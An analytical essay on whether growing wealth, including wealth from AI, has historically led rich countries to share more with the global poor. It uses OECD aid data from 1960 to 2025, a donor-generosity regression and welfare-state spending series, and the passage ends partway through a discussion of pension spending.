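# Does growing wealth make societies share more with the global poor? The historical record and what it implies for AI abundance

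## The claim that AI wealth will reach the world's poor

Many people who build or write about AI expect it to make rich countries far richer. Many of them also expect the world's poor to benefit, because generosity will then cost the rich so little. This second belief, the abundance assumption, is that wealth created by AI will lead rich societies or individuals to provide generously for people in poor countries.

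The claim matters because the leading AI companies, and the governments able to tax them, are in a handful of countries, while almost all of the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty live elsewhere. If the gains cross borders mainly as gifts, whoever holds the wealth must decide to give it. Newly rich countries and people have already had to decide how much to share with poorer people abroad. Incomes in the Western democracies have multiplied since 1960, the Gulf's oil exporters grew rich within a few years of 1973, and private fortunes have reached hundreds of billions of dollars.

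### Who expects what

The plainest recent statement of the claim is in *Open Thread 415* (January 2026) by Scott Alexander, the American psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. He calculates that if the economy grows a hundredfold, a person with no savings can stay as well off as today if charity and government welfare redistribute 1 per cent of all wealth. If it grows a millionfold, 0.0001 per cent is enough. By Alexander's figures, Americans already redistribute about 2 per cent of income through charity and 25 per cent through government, so he expects the rich to share enough. A year earlier, he had said only that the idea might turn out to be true, and had linked to an objection.

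Alexander was writing for what he calls "neurotic well-off people" in Silicon Valley, who worry about falling into a permanent underclass. He was not writing about the global poor, and his argument changes when applied to them. One per cent of a world economy a hundred times larger would equal today's entire world economy, which would be ample if it crossed borders. But the 25 per cent that reassures Alexander stays almost wholly inside the United States. The comparable figure for government aid to poor countries, averaged over the rich donors, is about a hundredth of that. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, the half-joking post that the thread clarifies, he relies instead on a pledge by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, to give a tenth of his wealth to the less fortunate.

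In the essay "Moore's Law for Everything", Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed an American Equity Fund (Altman, 2021). Large companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value every year, landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of the value of their land, and the fund would pay out to every citizen over 18. Altman estimated that after a decade each of 250 million American adults would receive about $13,500 a year. The total would be some $3.4 trillion a year, about nineteen times what all the rich democracies together gave in aid in 2025, but the design sets aside nothing for foreigners.

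At the seminar transcribed in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), Jenny Xiao asked Altman whether money would flow from the United States and Western Europe to Africa or Latin America. Altman replied that the world would "eventually need a global solution" but did not propose one. His first instinct, which he held with low confidence, was that low-wage countries would gain the most from AI, and he added that he "could be totally wrong". William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution who also spoke, expected resources to flow towards the leading rich countries in the meantime. OpenAI's later plan, published in April 2026, is still national in scope. According to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026), it describes a Public Wealth Fund whose proceeds "could be distributed directly to citizens".

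Amodei has written more about poor countries than either of them, and sounds less sure that AI wealth will reach them. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he compared income per head of about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa with about $75,000 in the United States, and wrote that it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest. In his dream scenario, which he says is "not what happens by default", poor countries grow by 20 per cent a year, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. At that rate $2,000 becomes about $12,400 in ten years, roughly China's level when he wrote. Most of the improvement would come from growth, with philanthropy in support.

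Amodei has since become more explicit about the difficulty of distribution. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that growth would come very easily but distribution would not, and that getting medicine to the developing world "won't happen on its own". When Patel asked whether the hope was simply that whoever got rich first would give money away, Amodei said philanthropy had "some role" but that he preferred growth within poor countries. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that wealthy individuals have an obligation to help and that governments will have to step in with progressive taxes. He ties those taxes to job loss and inequality, and does not propose sending the revenue abroad.

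Of the three, then, only Alexander predicts outright that people will give enough, and he had a different group of recipients in mind.

Matthew Yglesias, an American political columnist, thinks the prediction fails at this point. In *We may miss the sweatshops*, published in The Argument in early 2026, he is fairly relaxed about sharing within rich democracies, because they already have taxes and welfare states and their politicians need votes. Foreigners can't vote in those countries, and he finds "little precedent for large-scale, sustained transfers from rich countries to poor countries". He also expects automation to prevent poor countries from growing through cheap labour, as they have in the past. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and Patel, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It argues that once machines can fully replace workers,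 nearly all income will go to the owners of capital, and inequality will become extreme unless the world taxes capital globally or the rich become "unprecedentedly philanthropic". Both arguments assume that the generosity required has not yet been seen in history. Whether that is right is a factual question, but answering it requires a few definitions.

### Aid, effort and elasticity

Official development assistance, "aid" for short, means government grants and cheap loans intended to promote development and welfare in poorer countries. The Development Assistance Committee (DAC) decides what counts as aid and reports the totals each year. It is a group of mostly rich democracies within the OECD, an organisation that collects economic statistics for its members. The definition excludes private charity and the money that migrants send home, but includes some spending that never leaves the donor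 country, such as part of the cost of looking after refugees.

A donor's aid effort is its aid as a percentage of its gross national income (GNI), the total income of its residents in a year. A country that doubles its income and raises its aid by half gives more money but makes a smaller effort. The United Nations set a target of 0.7 per cent in 1970. In 2025 the DAC countries and associated donors gave 0.26 per cent, or $174.3 billion, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026).

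A simple formula connects giving to income:

G = aY^e

In the equation G = aY^e, G is the amount given, Y is the donor's income, a is a constant, and e is the income elasticity of giving, the percentage by which giving rises when income rises by one per cent. The share of income given is therefore aY^(e−1). As income grows, this share rises if e is above 1, stays constant if e equals 1, and falls if e is below 1, though the dollar amount still rises as long as e is above zero.

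The term a covers everything other than income that affects aid, such as elections, wars, ideology, guilt and the price of oil. Together these can outweigh the effect of income. Between 2024 and 2025, the donors' combined income rose from about $63 trillion to about $67 trillion in current dollars, as estimated from the published shares, but aid fell by 23.1 per cent in real terms, the largest annual drop on record (OECD 2026). No plausible value of e can account for that fall. Donors became less willing to give, which appears in the formula as a fall in a. Anyone who forecasts generosity from income alone assumes that a will stay constant through what may be a very turbulent period.

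### Three different claims

People who hold the abundance assumption rarely say which of three things they mean.

In the rising-share version of the claim, richer societies give away a larger fraction of what they have, so e is above 1. Supporting this requires cases where the same donor's effort rose with its income. Showing that richer countries give more than poorer ones at a single point in time is not enough, because those countries also differ in history and politics.

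The constant-share version requires less. Donors keep giving the same share of income (e = 1), so aid grows in proportion to the economy. Defenders of this version need to show that donors can hold that share steady for decades, and that the money goes to poor people rather than to other things that count as aid.

The final, cheap-goods version of the claim is that AI will make medicine, food, energy and teaching so cheap that a tiny share of rich countries' income will cover what the poor need, so the share they give could fall a good deal. Alexander's 0.0001 per cent reflects a similar idea. The relevant evidence is about prices and delivery, especially whether the poorest people actually get goods that cost very little to make.

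Mixing up these claims makes the assumption look safer than it is. People who doubt that voters will become more generous are told that voters won't need to, because there will be so much more wealth. People who doubt that the share going to the poor will hold steady are told that everything will be cheap. Both replies are reasonable, but each is a new claim that needs its own evidence.

### Why the share might rise

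The rising-share version has the most developed theory behind it, much of it from the Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman, whose book *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* came out in 2005. His *Economic Growth and the Moral Society* starts from the observation that people judge their lives by comparison with their own past and with the people around them, and soon get used to whatever they have. While living standards rise, people see that they are better off than they were, and they mind less if a neighbour or a newcomer gets ahead. He concludes that growth leads "more often than not to tolerance, generosity, democracy". Altman makes a related argument when he writes that without growth, voters seek to take money from each other.

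Friedman's argument is less reassuring than it first seems. He wants rising living standards to be "broadly distributed across the population at large", and an AI boom that enriches shareholders while other people lose their jobs would not meet that condition. The mechanism also depends on growth rather than wealth. The introduction to Friedman's talk in the Carnegie Council's *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) likewise credits steady growth "rather than just the level of living standards". By Friedman's reasoning, a society that became ten times richer and then stopped growing would get used to its wealth. The generosity he describes is also mainly an openness towards fellow members of one's own society, so he could be right even if the aid budget stayed flat.

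In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argues that human altruism began as an inherited disposition to help kin and members of one's own group, and that reasoning then extended it to outsiders. People who have to justify their conduct to others must give reasons that do not depend on who they are. Once they argue this way, they find it hard to explain why their concern should stop at the family, then the tribe, then the nation. If this circle of concern keeps widening, foreigners' claims should carry more weight with each generation.

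In this account, though, income does not directly widen people's concern for others. Wealth might do so indirectly, by paying for schooling and travel or by easing the fear that makes people favor their own group. Concern can also widen without leading people to give much money, since they can disapprove of cruelty to foreigners without paying to feed them. Singer's famous essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972) made this complaint, arguing that people in rich countries were giving far too little to the refugees of East Bengal, even though their societies were already among the richest that had ever existed.

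The third consideration is that aid to foreigners may be what economists call a luxury, a good on which people spend a growing share of their income as they get richer (its income elasticity is above 1). Food is the standard opposite case, since its share shrinks. The idea is plausible, because a government may pay for police, schools and pensions first and fund aid once those are secure. But the shares of a budget must add up to 100 per cent, so aid's share can grow only if another shrinks. Health care, pensions and defence also compete for the share no longer spent on food, and their beneficiaries, unlike most aid recipients, vote in the donor country. Spending data are needed to tell whether aid gains any of that share.

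### If incomes grew tenfold

Donors give $174.3 billion in aid, or 0.26 per cent of their combined income, which implies an income of about $67 trillion. If they keep giving the same share and their income grows tenfold, to $670 trillion, aid would also grow tenfold. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei considers a scenario of 10 to 20 per cent growth a year, at which income would reach that level in roughly 13 to 24 years. At 2 per cent a year, it would take well over a century.

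The same 0.26 per cent would then yield about $1.74 trillion a year. Spread over 800 million very poor people, that is nearly $2,200 each, or $6 a day. The World Bank's extreme poverty line is $3 a day, adjusted for local prices. On paper, then, giving a constant share would be enough to end extreme poverty several times over, without any increase in generosity.

That result no longer holds if effort falls to 0.05 per cent and only a sixth of aid reaches the least developed countries, the United Nations' list of the poorest and most vulnerable. The rest would go to middle-income countries, refugees inside the donor countries and other uses. The table keeps the 800 million for comparison, although some of them live in countries not on the list.

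| Donor income and aid effort | Elasticity implied by a tenfold rise | Aid per year | Per person, if all of it arrives | Per person, if a sixth arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $67 trillion, 0.26% (2025) | – | $174 billion | $218 | $36 |
| $670 trillion, 0.7% | 1.43 | $4.7 trillion | $5,870 | $980 |
| $670 trillion, 0.26% | 1 | $1.74 trillion | $2,180 | $363 |
| $670 trillion, 0.05% | 0.28 | $335 billion | $419 | $70 |

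The most important figure is at the bottom right. In that case, donors are ten times richer and give almost twice as many dollars as before, and the poorest receive $70 a year each, about 19 cents a day. That is double the 2025 figure but still very far from generous. When donors' income rises tenfold, the best outcome is more than eighty times the worst, and the whole difference comes from effort and targeting, which are political choices.

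These figures are illustrations, since agencies do not hand out aid in equal cash portions and the number of poor people will change. The constant-share figure also depends on the base year. At the 0.34 per cent that donors gave in 2024, it would be about $2,850 a head instead of $2,180.

### How far cheapness can go

The cheap-goods version of the claim relies on falling prices instead of more aid. Altman imagines housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years. After ten years they would cost a thirty-second of what they do now, and $36 would buy what about $1,160 buys today. At those prices, even the present small amount of aid would help a great deal.

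Multiplying this by the tenfold income would count the cheaper goods twice, because statisticians already count falling prices as growth when they measure real income. Cheaper goods add something only if the things poor people need fall in price faster than everything else, or if those things spread without anyone giving anything. Amodei points to mobile phones as an example of the second, since they spread across sub-Saharan Africa through ordinary markets, with no need for philanthropy.

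But prices do not all fall together. Altman concedes that American housing, health care and higher education became more expensive while televisions and computers became cheaper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, turns this into a general objection in *Universal Basic Income and Poverty* (2024). He imagines a country where food and large apartments are free but breathable air costs money, so the poor work sixty-hour weeks for horrible bosses to afford it. Lacking one necessity is enough to make a person poor, however much they have of the others. Yudkowsky adds that a hundredfold rise in productivity since medieval times has not ended that kind of desperation, and that he does not fully understand why.

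Yudkowsky's argument is thin evidence, because it rests on a parable and a puzzle and is mostly about poor people in rich countries. Someone without clean water or malaria drugs gains a great deal when those become cheap, whatever happens to rents. But Yudkowsky is right that anyone who expects AI to help the poor through cheaper goods must show that everything a poor person cannot do without will become cheap, and delivery is one of those things. Amodei, who is most optimistic about health, guesses that perhaps half of AI's medical benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. He says that this would take a huge effort in global health, philanthropy and political advocacy.

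## Official aid from the rich democracies, 1960 to 2025

The longest record of how much rich societies choose to give poorer ones each year comes from the donors on the Development Assistance Committee. Since 1960 these donors have become several times richer and now give several times as much money, but the share of their income that they give has fallen by almost half.

| Year | Aid, adjusted for inflation | In prices of | Aid effort |
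|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | about $42 billion | 2024 | 0.49% |
| 1992 | $60.0 billion | 2002 | 0.27–0.36% |
| 1997 | $45.7 billion | 2002 | about 0.22% |
| 2000 | $53.6 billion | 2002 | 0.21% |
| 2010 | $128.7 billion | 2010 | 0.32% |
| 2015 | about $165 billion | 2024 | 0.30% |
| 2023 | $229 billion | 2024 | 0.37% |
| 2025 | $165 billion | 2024 | 0.26% |

The amounts are comparable only where they use the same base year. The $165 billion for 2025 is the $174.3 billion mentioned earlier, restated in 2024 prices. The shares for 1960 and 2000 come from Voronoi (2025), a site that publishes data charts. Its $39 billion for 1960 is about $42 billion in 2024 prices. The amounts for 1992 to 2000 come from Development Initiatives, a research organisation that tracks aid, and those for 2023 and 2025 come from Devpolicy's *The confederacy of cutters* (2026). The OECD's *Development Co-operation Report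 2011* (2011) covers 2010, and ONE Data's *Official development assistance* gives the share for 2015. The amount for 2015 is approximate and is based on the OECD's remark that the latest cuts returned aid to its 2015 level.

The donors' combined income, calculated by dividing aid by aid effort, was about 7.4 times as large in 2025 as in 1960 after inflation. Income per head rose only about fourfold because populations grew and new members joined the committee. Aid also rose about fourfold. Measured against combined income, that gives an income elasticity of about 0.7 in the formula introduced earlier, or nearly 0.9 if the series stops at the 2023 peak. On these figures, both the rising-share and constant-share versions of the abundance assumption fail, though the constant-share version fails by less.

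The apparent trend depends heavily on the starting year, though. IPE Zone's *A Brief History of Foreign Aid Levels, 1960-2010* (2010) quotes an OECD summary in which aid effort fell between 1960 and 1970, then stayed between 0.27 and 0.36 per cent for a little over twenty years. The 2024 figure of 0.34 per cent is within that range. Between 1970 and 2024, donors appear to give a roughly constant share, with a deep dip in the middle, whereas between 2000 and 2023 the share appears to rise steeply with income. The elasticities above describe what happened without controlling for the many other things that were changing.

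### Why the share moved

The United States accounted for a large part of the early decline. It gave more than half of the committee's aid in the 1960s and about a quarter in the 1980s. Its aid effort was 0.597 per cent in 1963, 0.501 per cent in 1966 and 0.085 per cent in 1997, according to World Bank data on IndexMundi's *United States* page. The country grew much richer over those decades, so something other than income must explain the fall.

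Recessions were not the main reason either. According to the OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026), aid grew by 38 per cent during the oil shocks of 1973–79 and by 20 per cent during the debt crises of 1982–90. It also rose during the 2008 financial crisis and dipped only afterwards.

Aid fell by 24 per cent in real terms between 1992 and 1997, according to Development Initiatives. The OECD summary attributes the fall to governments cutting their deficits after the recession of the early 1990s. *Origins, evolution and future of global development cooperation* (Trzeciak-Duval, 2021), a history of the committee, attributes it to "aid fatigue" after the Cold War. *Determinants of Donor Generosity* (Fuchs, Dreher and Nunnenkamp, 2012) also cites doubts about whether aid worked, which became widespread in that decade. Because the three causes coincided, nobody can cleanly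 separate their effects. But donors had not cut aid by anything close to a quarter in earlier recessions, and this time the West no longer had a rival competing for the loyalty of poor countries.

The recovery began with a pledge by donors at a United Nations summit in Monterrey in 2002 to give an extra $16 billion a year by 2006. At Gleneagles in 2005, the leaders of the big economies promised another $50 billion and a doubling of aid to Africa by 2010. Critics calculated that donors fell short of the Gleneagles figure by more than a third. Even so, Development Initiatives (2013) found that aid grew by 63 per cent in real terms over the decade to 2010, and effort rose by about half.

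Security concerns also contributed to the recovery in aid. Fuchs and colleagues cite work showing that the United States raised its aid budget markedly after the attacks of September 2001. A separate study of 22 donors found that aid effort rose during the War on Terror but did not respond to the number of terrorist attacks. The recovery therefore came partly from public promises and partly from a new strategic motive. Income was growing too, but it had also grown in the 1990s, when aid fell.

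A change in how the OECD counts loans caused one break in the series, which does not reflect a change in generosity. Until 2018 the OECD counted loans on a cash basis, adding the whole sum to aid when a donor lent it and subtracting repayments of principal in later years. Since then the headline figure has included only the gift portion of a loan, which is what the borrower gains from terms softer than the market's. If a donor lends $100 million on terms that make 40 per cent of it a gift, the old method adds $100 million at once and subtracts $100 million over the life of the loan, while the new one adds $40 million and subtracts nothing.

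Long-run charts such as Our World in Data's *Foreign aid given as a share of national income* use the old method for earlier years and the new one for later years. The switch has little effect on the group's total, which in 2025 was only 1.6 per cent higher under the new method. It affects some individual donors more, making Japan's total that year 19.9 per cent higher and Canada's 28.5 per cent lower.

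### What the peak contained

Aid rose by about a third in real terms between 2019 and 2023, but it fell by 2 per cent if aid to Ukraine, the cost of refugees inside donor countries, and spending on COVID-19 are excluded, according to ONE Data, which is run by an anti-poverty campaign. The rise is therefore weaker evidence of growing generosity than the total suggests. *Global aid gap widens as major donors prioritize higher military spending* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which tracks military spending, similarly reports that core aid stopped growing in 2021 and that the war in Ukraine temporarily obscured this.

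The OECD's more favourable breakdown shows that spending on development projects and technical help, excluding refugee costs, emergency relief and debt relief, grew by 24.2 per cent between 2019 and 2024. That category still includes projects in Ukraine, so the growth does not contradict ONE Data's result. Most of the poor countries people associate with aid received little or none of the increase.

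Official aid in 2025 included $23.0 billion that donor countries spent on refugees within their own borders, or 13.2 per cent of the total. Sheltering people who fled war is generous, but economists have long objected to counting it as aid. The OECD's *The Evolution of ODA* (2013) proposed a stricter measure, called Official Development Effort, which would exclude spending on refugees, foreign students and publicity about development, and would count only the subsidy in loans. The OECD's Development Assistance Committee later adopted a version of the loan proposal but still counts refugee costs.

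The OECD (2025) reported that 35.6 per cent of the bilateral aid that donors could assign to a purpose in 2023 and 2024 had climate aims, with an emphasis on cutting emissions. Lower emissions benefit everyone, including donors. A solar plant in a middle-income country may be an excellent use of money but do little for the very poor.

Ukraine then became the largest single recipient on record. Donor countries and EU institutions gave it $44.9 billion in 2025, compared with $28.1 billion for all of the least developed countries, a group of over 40 with more than a billion people. These figures use the old cash method, so they count $20.4 billion of EU loans to Ukraine in full, although the loans' gift value was only $2.4 billion. With those loans counted at their gift value, Ukraine received about $27 billion, roughly as much as the least developed countries combined.

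The $28.1 billion is about a sixth of total aid, the fraction used in the earlier calculation of what might reach the very poor. These countries also receive some money through the World Bank and the United Nations.

"Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?" (2000), by the economists Alberto Alesina and David Dollar, is the best-known study of where aid goes. It found that donors favoured their former colonies and political allies, and that these ties mattered about as much as a recipient's poverty or the quality of its policies.

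In 2025 the United States cut its aid to Ukraine by 91.1 per cent and also cut its aid to the poorest countries. Other donors more than made up for the cut to Ukraine. 23 countries on the committee gave it more than the year before, the EU institutions increased their support by 65.2 per cent, and Ukraine's total rose by 18.7 per cent. Donors did not make up for the cut to the least developed countries, whose total fell by 22.3 per cent. European governments found the money where their own security was at stake. Some of that money was lent rather than given, but they could also have lent to poor countries such as Malawi.

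### The fall in 2025

*Six decades of ODA* (OECD, 2020), published during the pandemic, suggested that aid could remain dependable in a crisis, and for a few years it did. The next table compares the change in aid with economic growth, using the OECD's figures.

| Year | GDP growth | Change in aid, real terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −4.1% | +4.0% |
| 2021 | +6.3% | +8.1% |
| 2022 | +3.3% | +16.8% |
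| 2023 | +1.8% | +1.0% |
| 2024 | +1.8% | −6.1% |
| 2025 | +1.7% | −23.1% |

Aid rose in the one year when the economy shrank, and had its worst year on record when growth was ordinary. Six years are too few to estimate anything, but they show that a year's growth is a poor predictor of that year's aid. The final figures for 2025 are due in December 2026 and may change the numbers slightly.

The American cut, discussed in its own section below, accounts for three-quarters of the fall, but 26 of the 34 donors reduced their aid. France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States all did so in the same year for the first time. Aid from donors other than the United States fell by between 8 and 9 per cent. The cuts also went beyond the temporary items that had raised aid to its peak. Spending on ordinary development projects fell by 26.3 per cent, also a record, and emergency relief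 fell by 35.8 per cent.

Many governments said they needed the money for defence. World military spending reached $2.9 trillion in 2025, according to SIPRI, more than sixteen times the committee's aid. *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that spending outside the United States rose by 9.2 per cent. That is about $160 billion, although it includes Russia, China and other countries that are not on the committee. The committee's non-American donors cut their aid by about $13 billion.

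Aid cuts can hardly pay for rearmament. Tian (2026), in *Rising Military Spending in the Context of Falling Development Assistance*, examined Germany and the United Kingdom and concluded that the savings from aid were small beside the planned military increases. Competition with defence does not explain the largest aid cut either, which was made by the United States. American military spending fell by 7.5 per cent in 2025, as SIPRI reported in April 2026, mainly because Washington approved no new military aid for Ukraine.

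Defence spending looks more like a justification for cutting aid than a budget constraint that forces the cuts. That should worry anyone who expects abundance to make generosity easy, because a government can find aid unaffordable even when the sum is tiny. Few voters who feel threatened defend aid, so a minister can cut it to show resolve at little political risk. SIPRI estimates that needs could reach $326 billion in 2028 and leave a gap of $179 billion, about 6 per cent of what the world now spends on its armed forces.

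The OECD expects the decline to continue. In April 2026 it projected a further fall of 5.8 per cent for the year, and by June, after surveying donors, it had revised that to 6.9 per cent. Aid would then be $152 billion in 2024 prices, or 0.23 per cent of income. The share would fall to 0.21 per cent by 2028, its level in 2000 at the bottom of the post-Cold War slump. If donors kept to their 2025 share, aid would grow by 4.4 per cent by 2028 instead of falling by 9.9 per cent. The projection may be too hopeful, since the OECD assumes an unchanged share for any donor that has not announced its plans.

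The poorest countries lose most. Direct aid from donor countries to the least developed countries fell by 25.8 per cent in 2025, and the OECD expects it to fall another 10.9 per cent in 2026, to its lowest level since the early 2000s. The OECD also expects money for malaria control to fall by up to 59.6 per cent between 2024 and 2026. Malaria drugs and bed nets are already cheap, but donors are withdrawing the money used to deliver them. The idea that AI could help the global poor by making goods cheaper therefore already faces a delivery problem.

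### What rising income predicts

The record so far suggests that politics affected aid more than income did. The raw series cannot confirm this, because income might have been pushing aid up while other forces pushed it down. Fuchs and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to separate these influences. They tested 16 hypotheses about what makes a country give a larger share of its income, using 690 yearly observations from 22 donor countries between 1976 and 2008.

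In simplified form, their main equation is:

effort this year = 0.753 × effort last year + 0.166 × ln(income per head last year) + other factors + donor effect + year effect

The first term captures inertia. Aid projects run for several years and budgets change slowly, so about three-quarters of any change in effort carries over into the next year. In the second term, "ln" is the natural logarithm, so a given percentage rise in income has the same effect in the equation at any income level. The donor effect is a constant for each country that accounts for lasting differences between donors, such as Norway being more generous than Italy. The year effect is a constant for each year that accounts for events affecting all donors at once, such as a famine or the end of the Cold War.

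A rise of 10 per cent in income per head adds 0.166 × ln(1.1), or about 0.016 percentage points, to effort in the first year. If income stays at its higher level, the same amount is added each year and about three-quarters of the previous year's total carries over, so the increase levels off at 0.016 ÷ (1 − 0.753), or about 0.065 points. That is over 9 per cent of the 0.7 per cent target.

Doubling income takes about 7.3 successive rises of 10 per cent, so it should add about 0.47 points (7.3 × 0.065). This is a very strong effect, equivalent to an income elasticity of about 3 for a donor giving 0.3 per cent. If the estimate applied to all donors growing together, it would be the best possible support for the rising-share version.

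The equation fits the history very badly. Income per head in the donor countries has roughly doubled since the mid-1970s, when the group gave about a third of one per cent of national income in aid. The equation would put that share near 0.8 per cent today, but since then it has peaked at 0.37 per cent and is now 0.26. Slow budget adjustment does not explain the gap, because with inertia of 0.753 more than nine-tenths of the effect should arrive within ten years.

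### Why the prediction failed

One explanation is that the year effects remove everything donors have in common, so the estimate uses only differences between donors. It shows that a country whose income grows faster than the others' tends to raise its effort more than they do. If every donor's income doubled in the same year and none changed the share it gives, the year effects would absorb the whole change and the coefficient on income would not move. We therefore cannot use this estimate to learn what happens when all donors grow rich together, which is the case that matters for most forecasts of abundance.

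Relative income could matter more than absolute income here. Governments may judge their wealth by comparison, as Friedman says people do, and those whose countries have pulled ahead of their neighbours may feel pressure to do their share. If all countries grew richer at the same rate, none would pull ahead, and growth would not add to that pressure. This is a guess about motives, which the regression does not test.

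The other explanation is that wealth did raise effort but something else cancelled the gain. Fuchs and colleagues provide some evidence for this. When they replaced the year effects in their equation with measures of factors that affect all donors, the income coefficient shrank from 0.166 to 0.103 but remained statistically significant. With the inertia estimated in that version, a doubling of income still predicts a rise of about 0.27 points. They also varied the other factors in up to 7,175 combinations, and income stayed significant in almost all of them.

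Fuchs and colleagues suggest that the opposing force may be the end of the Cold War, government debt or free-riding. The end of the Cold War is the most convincing candidate, and its timing fits the slump in aid in the 1990s. They built an index of military spending by the Soviet bloc, and later by Russia, with 1985 set at 100. A 10-point rise in the index was associated with a rise in Western aid effort of 0.009 points in the short run, or about 0.034 points in the long run once inertia is included. For example, an 80-point fall in the index would eventually lower aid effort by 0.27 points, the same amount that a doubling of income adds in the version without year effects.

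The idea that foreign threats raise aid fits later years less well. Donors increased their aid effort from 2000 without a rival on the scale of the Soviet Union, and in 2025 European governments facing a growing military threat cut aid and cited defence as the reason. Threats seem to raise aid when rivals are competing for influence in poor countries and to lower it when the danger is at the donor's own border, and a single coefficient cannot represent both effects.

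Some evidence supports debt as an explanation for lower aid. Donors with heavier debts gave less, though after 1990 this effect falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The OECD also lists deficit-cutting among the reasons for the current decline in aid.

Free-riding means that a donor gives less when others give more, and the 1976–2008 data show this pattern. It would help reconcile the two explanations. If growing wealth raises each country's aid, but each gives less when others give more, then a country that gets rich alone will raise its effort by more than countries that get rich together. Free-riding donors should also give more when others give less, but when the United States cut its aid by more than half in 2025, most other donors cut theirs too. Budgets take time to adjust, so one year doesn't settle the question. But the effect was already statistically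 insignificant in the post-1990 data, and apart from Ukraine there is little sign of it now.

In the version without year effects, donors with more international ties, measured by an index of political globalisation, gave a larger share. Those ties increased over the period, which should have raised aid effort further, so there is even more of the shortfall to explain.

The published version, *Determinants of Donor Generosity* (Fuchs, Dreher and Nunnenkamp 2014), extends the data to 2011. Income still matters when the equation includes donor effects, which control for permanent differences between countries, but its influence is weaker without them. This is because wealth and generosity are less closely linked across countries than within a country over time. The United States, for example, was among the richest donors throughout the period but, for most of it, among the least generous relative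 to income. Earlier research was also mixed, and two of the seven studies of income per head reviewed in the 2012 paper found no significant positive effect on aid effort.

In more recent SIPRI work, Tian modelled how donors had responded to global needs in the past and found that present and planned aid falls far below what that pattern would predict. Fuchs and colleagues, by contrast, found that the needs of poor countries did not raise total giving, though they may affect how donors divide it. The two studies cover different years and measure need differently. Neither gives much reason to expect donors to respond to rising need in the next few years, since Tian's model suggests they have already stopped doing so.

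Higher income probably raises aid effort somewhat, by less than 0.47 points per doubling, but so weakly that politics can outweigh it for decades. Institutions can matter as much as substantial income growth. In the 2012 estimates, a donor with an aid agency separate from its foreign ministry gave 0.038 points more, about what a 26 per cent rise in income would add in the first year, although that result disappears in the 2014 version without donor effects.

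How far these estimates apply to AI depends on which countries it enriches. If AI raises incomes across all the donors, the estimate with year effects cannot predict the change in aid, and the estimate without them holds only if debt, war and voters' mood stay as they are. If AI makes the United States much richer than its peers, the estimate with year effects becomes relevant, and it would predict a large rise in American aid effort from a very low base. For a tenfold increase in income, it would add about 1.5 percentage points, taking a donor from 0.26 per cent to 1.8 per cent, far above anything the group has ever given. That figure extrapolates well beyond the data, since no donor in the sample came near a tenfold rise.

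## Social spending at home, and what voters say about sharing abroad

Rich societies share through welfare states as well as aid, and the money they redistribute within their own borders has grown much faster than their incomes. So despite the weak record on aid, growing wealth may still make societies share more, though more with people at home than with people abroad.

The longest series comes from *Social spending and the welfare state*, a chapter for the OECD by the economic historian Peter Lindert. The series counts government spending on health care, pensions, unemployment, families and housing, but not schools.

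| Social spending, % of GDP | 1910 | 1930 | 1960 | 1980 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.4 | 2.7 | 10.2 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| France | 0.8 | 1.1 | 13.4 | 20.1 | 31.0 |
| Germany | 0.6 | 5.0 | 18.1 | 21.8 | 25.9 |
| Sweden | 1.0 | 2.6 | 10.8 | 24.8 | 26.3 |
| United States | 0.6 | 0.6 | 7.3 | 12.8 | 19.4 |
| Japan | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 21.3 |

Lindert reports that private and religious charity almost never reached 1 per cent of national income between 1500 and 1820, so government social spending did more than replace it.

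From 1960 to 2010, the average social spending share in these six countries rose from 10.6 to 24.4 per cent, while the aid effort of the rich donors fell from 0.49 to 0.32 per cent. Social spending thus went from roughly 22 times aid to roughly 76 times, although the comparison is loose because the six countries are not the whole donor group. In the earlier formula, the income elasticity of sharing was above 1 at home and below 1 abroad.

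### Why sharing grew at home

The simplest explanation is Wagner's law, the claim by the nineteenth-century German economist Adolph Wagner that public spending takes a growing share of income as a country develops. A good deal of evidence supports it. Lindert finds a correlation of 0.77 between income per head and social spending as a share of GDP across 70 countries in 2010. He also writes in *Findings* (2009) that social programmes, rather than defence or transport, account for most of the growth of government over two centuries.

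But social spending has often not risen in step with income. Britain spent 2.7 per cent of GDP on poor relief in 1820 and 0.9 per cent in 1880, despite becoming far richer. Parliament cut relief sharply in 1834, two years after it had extended the vote to middle-class men but not to labourers. The United States spent 0.6 per cent in both 1910 and 1930, then 6.2 per cent by 1940, after the Depression and the New Deal. For several decades before 1960, the correlation between income and social spending across countries disappears, because Argentina, Australia, Canada and the United States were rich and spent little. Sweden and the Netherlands now spend a smaller share of GDP than they did in 1990. Income seems to limit how much a country can spend without determining when or whether it does so.

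In *Growing Public*, Lindert attributes the rise in social spending to a combination of political voice, ageing and income growth. As the vote spread to poorer men and to women, people who stood to gain from social programmes could demand them. As populations aged, more voters drew pensions or soon would.

Ageing did not work by arithmetic alone, as an identity in Lindert's OECD chapter makes clear:

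pension spending as a share of GDP = elderly share of the population × support ratio

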